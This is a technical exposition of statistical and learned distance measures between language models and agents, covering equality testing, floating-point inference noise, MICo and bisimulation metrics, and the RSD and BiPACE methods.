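### Why a passed test doesn't establish equality

A test rejects equality when the samples would be very unlikely if they came from one model. If it doesn't reject, the models may be equal or the test may have had too little data. As in the guessing game, with $n$ responses, any test's chance of rejecting exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$. For $\delta=0.0001$ and 250 responses, this limit is 0.025, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject at most 7.5% of the time, even though the models differ.

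Samples alone may not reveal even a large distance. Two models might each sample uniformly from a set of $10^{12}$ meaningless strings. The two sets could be identical, giving a total variation of 0, or have nothing in common, giving 1. An observer who knows nothing about the sets cannot tell which is true until a string appears twice, which takes about a million draws.

Comparing resemblance avoids the need for repeats but can miss differences. Gao and colleagues point out that their measure can be zero for different models. For example, one model might answer "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both write "yes" half the time at each position, so the measure is zero, even though the models never give the same answer and $\delta=1$.

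A test also covers only the prompts it uses. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the real model.

Rejecting equality doesn't show that the difference is large. The method based on near-tied tokens detects a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, even though that step may change almost nothing a user would notice. A developer who has fine-tuned a model already knows that it has changed, so the useful result is an upper limit on the size of the change. The estimator based on token probabilities provides one. If it gives 0.02 for a prompt, with an error of at most 0.01, the developer can be 95% confident that $\delta$ is no more than 0.03 for that prompt.

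### Numerical noise

The estimator assumes that we know the token probabilities exactly, but the same weights can give different probabilities from one run to the next. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1. The order can change with the type and number of processors, and with the other requests that a server handles at the same time.

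Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models in 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The models always picked the most likely token, so every run should have given the same text. In BF16, over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems differed between setups, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's BF16 accuracy across setups was 9 percentage points.

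Differences in the text can exaggerate differences in the probabilities. In one reported example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, while in another setup "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The chosen word changed from "know" to "have", but the total variation distance between the two distributions was only about 0.03, though that is still large for a single token.

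Most tokens vary much less. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated each prompt 50 times alongside different batches of other requests and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The noise was greatest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where two or more tokens are plausible. It grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches. The two studies changed different conditions, so a developer should measure the noise in their own setup.

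The type of model also matters. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the software that trains a model with the software that generates its text. For an ordinary model, the differences stayed close to zero. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, most differences were small but some were very large, partly because a rounding error can change which sub-networks the model uses.

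### Comparing the reference with itself

Noise in the probabilities makes the estimate of $\delta$ too high, because the minimum keeps errors that lower the ratio $p_t/q_t$ and discards those that raise it above 1. If $p$ and $q$ are identical, and rounding multiplies their measured ratio by 0.999 or 1.001 at random, the minimum averages 0.9995 per token. Over 500 tokens the product averages $0.9995^{500}\approx 0.78$, so the estimated distance is 0.22 when the true distance is 0.

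The estimate of total variation is affected much less, because it multiplies the ratios first, so opposite errors cancel. In this example it would be about 0.009. Errors still build up over a long response. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the gap between training and generation software grows with response length in BF16. In FP16, which uses more of its 16 bits for precision, the gap was about 24 times smaller.

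A developer should therefore first run the whole procedure on two copies of the reference model, with one copy on the hardware and software that will run the fine-tuned model. The result shows how large a distance can arise without fine-tuning. *QUADS* (2026) calls the mismatch between two pieces of software running the same weights "engine drift", and treats it as a lower limit on any measured mismatch.

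Subtracting this result isn't safe. Suppose the reference model in setup 1 is 0.04 from the same model in setup 2, and the fine-tuned model in setup 1 is 0.05 from the reference model in setup 2. If these are true distances, the triangle inequality implies only that fine-tuning moved the model by between 0.01 and 0.09 within setup 1.

Removing the noise is better. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) compared setups that split a model across different numbers of processors. In BF16, the largest gap in a token's probability averaged 0.008 to 0.032, depending on the model and test set. Software that fixes the order of additions reduced this gap to exactly zero. Computing in FP32 also removes nearly all the noise, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise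 stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

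## Learned bisimulation distances for language-model agents

Agents that call tools and talk to users can often phrase the same step in many ways, so comparing them token by token exaggerates their differences. Using coarser labels avoids this but makes the best coupling hard to compute. Reinforcement learning researchers avoid that computation by training neural networks to predict distances from sampled runs. The simplification that makes this practical also changes what a distance of zero means.

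### Independent runs instead of the best coupling

Castro and colleagues introduced MICo, short for *matching under independent couplings*, in 2021. It has the same form as the on-policy metric, but it draws the two next states independently instead of looking for the coupling that keeps them closest:

$$U(x,y)=|R^{\pi}(x)-R^{\pi}(y)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid y)}\big[U(x',y')\big].$$

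Because the equation for $U$ has no minimum, one pair of sampled transitions is enough to update an estimate. Suppose one run earns $r$ and moves from $x$ to $x'$, and another earns $\tilde r$ and moves from $y$ to $y'$. The algorithm moves its current estimate of $U(x,y)$ slightly towards $|r-\tilde r|+\gamma U(x',y')$. If rewards depend only on the state, the estimates converge to $U$, provided that the algorithm keeps updating every pair and shrinks its steps at a suitable rate. The Kantorovich lifting is harder to estimate this way because two small samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly, so even their best coupling gives a positive distance when the true distance is zero.

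MICo also takes less computation when all the probabilities are known. For $n$ states, each round takes on the order of $n^4$ operations, compared with about $n^5$ in practice for the bisimulation metric. MICo still bounds the difference in value between two states under the policy.

### A fair coin's distance from itself

Suppose each state is a coin toss that leads to heads, with reward 1, or tails, with reward 0. Ignoring the discount, the MICo distance between two coins is the probability that independent tosses of them differ. A fair coin is at distance 0.5 from every coin, including itself, the 48/52 coin and one that always lands heads, because an independent fair toss differs from any result half the time. If a reference model behaved like the fair coin, MICo would give the same distance for every possible fine-tuned version.

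Castro and colleagues call this kind of function a *diffuse metric*. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but a state can be at a positive distance from itself. The triangle inequality then implies $U(x,x)\le 2U(x,y)$, so a state with a positive self-distance is also at a positive distance from every other state. They describe the self-distance as zero only for a deterministic process, but it is also zero for a random process whose randomness never affects the rewards.

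For text with visible tokens, a model's self-distance is close to its maximum. If two independent runs of the model produce the same token with probability 0.9 at each step, they produce the same 500 tokens with probability $0.9^{500}\approx 10^{-23}$.

### Subtracting the self-distances

The obvious repair is to subtract half of each state's self-distance:

$$\Pi U(x,y)=U(x,y)-\tfrac12U(x,x)-\tfrac12U(y,y).$$

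For two coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, this *reduced* distance works out as $(p-q)^2$.

| Coins | Best coupling | MICo | Reduced MICo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and fair | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fair and 48/52 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| Fair and always heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Castro and colleagues used the reduced distance in 2021 without knowing whether it could be negative. They settled this in 2023 with a *kernel*, a measure of similarity that behaves like an inner product between vectors. For rewards between −1 and 1, Castro and colleagues define

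$$k(x,y)=1-\tfrac12|R^{\pi}(x)-R^{\pi}(y)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x',y')\big],$$

again with independent next states. The kernel represents each state as a vector, and the squared distance between two vectors is $k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)$. They prove that this equals the reduced MICo distance, which is therefore never negative and always zero between a state and itself.

Does zero now mean identical behaviour? The definitions give an answer that the paper does not spell out. Let $F_t(z)$ and $G_t(z)$ be the probabilities that the reward at step $t$ is at most $z$, starting from $x$ and $y$. Then

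$$\Pi U(x,y)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\int\big(F_t(z)-G_t(z)\big)^2\,dz.$$

The reduced distance is zero exactly when the rewards have the same distribution at each step, even if the dependence between steps differs. If "yes" earns 1 and "no" earns 0, the distance is therefore zero between the earlier model that writes "yes yes" or "no no" and the one that writes "yes no" or "no yes". If every prefix has its own reward, the rewards determine the whole text, so zero again means that the two models write each text with the same probability. If the only reward is a final score, zero means that the scores have the same distribution.

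The repaired distance also no longer bounds the difference in values. In an example from the 2021 paper, state $x$ gives a reward of 1 and then either stays put or moves to $y$ with equal probability, while $y$ gives no reward forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values differ by 1.82 but the reduced distance is only 1.29. The 2023 paper restores a bound by adding $\sqrt2\,\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of the next state's reward. In this example the added term is 7.07, so the bound is very loose.

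For a single final score between 0 and 1 and no discount, the formula with $F_t$ and $G_t$ gives a more useful bound, with the expected scores differing by at most $\sqrt{\Pi U}$. Because of the square root, a network's estimate of the reduced distance that is too low by 0.01 can hide a change of 0.1 in the expected score.

A network also needs enough dimensions to represent the distances. Castro and colleagues prove that $8\ln(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to keep every reduced distance among $n$ distinct states within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its true value. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 11,000 dimensions for a million states and 4.6 million for the $10^{2500}$ prefixes of a 500-token response. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

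### How learned metrics fail

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a method by Zhang and colleagues, trains a network to turn each state into a vector so that distances between vectors match the on-policy metric. The transition probabilities are unknown, so DBC trains a second network to predict them. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong identified two ways this can fail.

Learned bisimulation distances can keep growing during training. The range of rewards limits the true distances, but predicted next states may lie further apart than any real states. This increases the training targets, so the network learns to place its state vectors further apart, and the next predictions lie further apart still. This happened in a pole-balancing task where the agent earned rewards only within 1% of the usual range of angles. Capping the length of the vectors kept training stable.

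The other failure is a collapse, in which the network learns to treat all states alike while the agent is earning the same reward everywhere. The agent may be unable to find the states where rewards differ. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added a bonus for reaching unpredictable states, and trained the network to predict which action led from one state to the next. In a car-driving task with rare rewards and irrelevant inputs, every method without the bonus stayed near zero reward. DBC with the bonus was unstable, and only versions that also capped the vectors' length solved the task.

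Even a stable network can be badly wrong if its predictions are slightly off. With $c_R=0.1$ and $c_T=\gamma=0.9$, their bound on the error in a state's value includes a term equal to 1,800 times the prediction error, measured by the lifted distance between the true and predicted transitions. A prediction error of 0.01 makes this term 18, although values can't exceed 10.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) tested whether learning a metric helps by comparing five metric-learning methods, including MICo and DBC, with two that learn no metric. The comparison covered 370 combinations of task and irrelevant noise, using 20 simulated robot tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with images. Metric-learning methods came first on both kinds of input, but the two methods without a metric did well, and DBC was consistently the worst.

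Much of the methods' success came from parts other than the learned distance. DeepMDP, one of the simpler methods, learns to predict rewards and its own next internal state. Layer normalisation, a standard technique for rescaling a network's internal vectors, raised DeepMDP's average reward from 168 to 926 out of 1,000 on a hard task in which a robot finger turns an object. The best metric-learning method scored 917 with the same technique.

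Luo and colleagues also trained separate networks on the metric alone for six tasks. These networks learned to ignore some of the noise, but less than networks trained to predict their next internal state. Adding the metric to that prediction task generally didn't help. MICo scored low on this test, as expected of a distance that isn't zero between equivalent states. The test checks only whether equivalent states are closer together than unrelated ones, so a good score wouldn't show that the distances are accurate.

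### Judging whether two actions mean the same thing

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, a paper by researchers at SAP, applies MICo to language-model agents. Its aim is to measure how differently an agent behaves when it starts the same task twice. Most such tasks have no reward at each step, so the paper replaces the difference in reward with a judgement of meaning. A language model compares the two actions and gives a score:

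$$d(a,a')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if each action entails the other},\\ 1 & \text{if either contradicts the other},\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two calls to the same tool with equivalent arguments score 0, and calls with conflicting arguments score 1. The distance between two conversations is the expected score for the next actions plus $\gamma$ times the expected distance between the conversations that follow. Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) is the self-distance of a conversation $s$, which is the expected discounted disagreement between two independent runs:

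$$U(s,s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,d(a_t,a'_t)\Big].$$

The positive self-distance that makes MICo awkward as a metric is here the quantity of interest. With $\gamma=0.8$, it lies between 0 and 5.

The runs stay paired turn by turn, even if they do the same things in a different order. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first, the judge finds a contradiction at both turns. Those two turns contribute $1+0.8=1.8$, although the customer ends up with the same bookings.

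For training, the researchers collected 30 runs on each of 13 airline service tasks from τ²-bench and eight runs on each of 29 tasks from ToolSandbox, which covers jobs such as managing a calendar. GPT-4.1 judged the pairs of actions. A fixed text-embedding model turns each conversation into numbers, and a small network maps these to a 256-dimensional vector. The training target is the sum of the discounted judgements for three turns and the network's own estimate for the rest. After training, the squared length of a conversation's vector, times a constant, gives its RSD without any further runs.

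### What a low score guarantees

If the score is $U$, two independent next actions contradict each other with probability at most $U$. By Markov's inequality, the total discounted disagreement reaches $\delta$ with probability at most $U/\delta$. By a further theorem, if $U<1/4$, some class of equivalent actions has probability at least $1-2U$. With $U=0.1$, the agent takes essentially the same next action at least 80% of the time.

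The proof of that theorem is short. Let $p_k$ be the probability of class $k$. Two independent actions fall in different classes with probability $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, and each such pair scores at least 0.5. So

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)\le U,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \max_k p_k\ \ge\ \sum_k p_k^2\ \ge\ 1-2U.$$

This assumes that mutual entailment is transitive, so that it sorts actions into classes. Approximate matching usually isn't transitive, so a judge that tolerates small differences may break the assumption. Suppose an agent says that a refund will take about 10, 12 or 14 days, each with probability 1/3, and then stops. If the judge accepts a two-day gap as equivalent and labels a four-day gap neutral, the score is $\tfrac29\times 0.5\approx 0.11$. The theorem would then imply that some class has probability at least 78%, but no set of mutually equivalent answers has probability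 above 67%.

The judge, GPT-4.1, also makes mistakes. It labelled 97.6% of 1,602 pairs of identical tool calls equivalent and 2.3% contradictory. If it made errors at this rate on every turn, a perfectly repeatable agent with a long task would score about 0.12 instead of 0. Other large language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on at least 95% of pairs, but DeBERTa, a smaller model built for judging entailment, agreed on only 41.6%. The paper proves that the score is off by at most the judge's worst error, plus an error from compressing the conversation, divided by $1-\gamma$. Since the judge sometimes labels identical actions contradictory, its worst error is 1 and the bound is 5, the entire range of the score.

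### Results on two benchmarks

The researchers then fine-tuned agents to lower their predicted RSD. They tested each agent on eight tasks per benchmark and ran each task eight times, for 64 runs. The table shows the disagreement that GPT-4.1 found between the runs of Qwen-2.5 agents with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | ToolSandbox | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.873 |
| Lower RSD | 0.317 | 0.875 |
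| Less random choice of tokens | 0.400 | 0.877 |
| Less varied meaning in each reply | 0.440 | 0.860 |
| Imitation of expert runs | 0.664 | 0.800 |

On ToolSandbox, training on RSD cut disagreement by more than half, though making the agent's token choices less random achieved most of that reduction. On τ²-bench, RSD training didn't help. Even 0.317 is above the 1/4 that the theorem about classes requires. GPT-4.1 also supplied the judgements for training, so some of the improvement may reflect what this judge accepts. Eight tasks per benchmark are too few to show how well the method works in general.

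A separate measure, the variation in each agent's progress between runs divided by its average progress, fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was again the 7-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, partly because it failed more consistently on one task, where its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. Average final progress improved in all eight combinations, but on ToolSandbox the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate fell from 29.7% to 25.0%, or from 19 runs to 16.

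### Comparing an agent with a reference

RSD compares an agent only with itself. An agent that always deletes the customer's booking and one that always confirms it both score 0, so the score would not change if fine-tuning turned one into the other.

To measure drift, we would need to run both agents from the same starting conversations, with the same tools and simulated user. Eight runs of each agent give 64 pairs between the agents and 28 pairs within each, from which we can compute the three averages that the reduced distance requires. The trained network can't supply these averages because its only input is the conversation, so it produces the same vector for both agents. It would need another input identifying the agent, much as the side-by-side construction has two copies of each prefix.

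The three-valued judgement causes a further difficulty. The 2023 paper points out that this kind of subtraction is sure to give a non-negative result only if the underlying distance is of *negative type*, a condition that differences in reward satisfy. The judgement of meaning does not always satisfy it. Suppose one agent tells the customer that a flight leaves on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, with equal probability, and another says that it leaves from gate 1, 2 or 3. Two different days contradict each other, as do two different gates, but a day and a gate are neutral. Each agent is at distance 2/3 from itself and only 1/2 from the other, so the reduced distance is

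$$\tfrac12-\tfrac13-\tfrac13=-\tfrac16.$$

Sorting actions into fixed categories avoids this. If two actions score 0 when they share a category and 1 otherwise, and the agents choose category $k$ with probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$, the reduced distance for one step is $\tfrac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two agents choose each category with the same probability. For the days and gates it is 1/3. Over several steps, each category would also have to record the earlier steps. Otherwise the comparison could miss how one step depends on another, as it did for the models that write "yes" and "no".

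### Grouping an agent's steps by its hidden states

*BIPACE* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for MICo to train agents. When an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, it is hard to know which steps helped. An earlier method, GiGPO, compares steps that different runs took after seeing exactly the same observation. A step with no match can't be compared this way, and early in training 34.2% of GiGPO's groups contained only one step.

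BiPACE instead compares the model's *hidden states*, the internal vectors it computes while reading a prompt. For each step, it takes the vector from a fixed late layer and adds the step to the group with the nearest centre if the cosine distance is within a threshold, which is 0.10 for the larger model. Otherwise the step starts a new group. This halved the share of single-step groups early in training, to 17.3%. Within each group, BiPACE then compares the average later reward of steps that took the same action with the average for the whole group.

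The table gives success rates for models with 7 billion parameters. HGPO is a later variant of GiGPO that also matches the recent history.

| Benchmark | GiGPO | HGPO | BiPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 90.8% | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 75.2% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 87.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% |

The ALFWorld result is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BiPACE reached 93.5% on the same tasks, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO. These are peak scores on the validation tasks, and reporting peaks favours methods whose results fluctuate.

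In Wang and colleagues' experiments on ALFWorld, most of the gain came from comparing actions. Grouping prompts by hidden states alone raised success from 90.8% to 93.0%. Comparing actions while grouping prompts by their spelling raised it to 95.4%. Grouping by hidden states instead of spelling added only 1.7 points, which is weak evidence that hidden states capture similarity in behaviour.

Wang and colleagues prove that grouping adds little bias if all the steps in a group are close under MICo, and treat cosine distance as an empirical substitute. But the two distances differ even when a state is compared with itself. The cosine distance is zero because the hidden states are identical, while the MICo distance may be large if the agent acts randomly. Cosine distance is more like the reduced distance, which doesn't bound differences in value.

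Hidden states have a more basic limitation as a measure of drift, because fine-tuning can rearrange them without changing the output. It can also change only the layers after the one BiPACE reads, which would leave the hidden states at that layer the same even if the model's answers changed completely.
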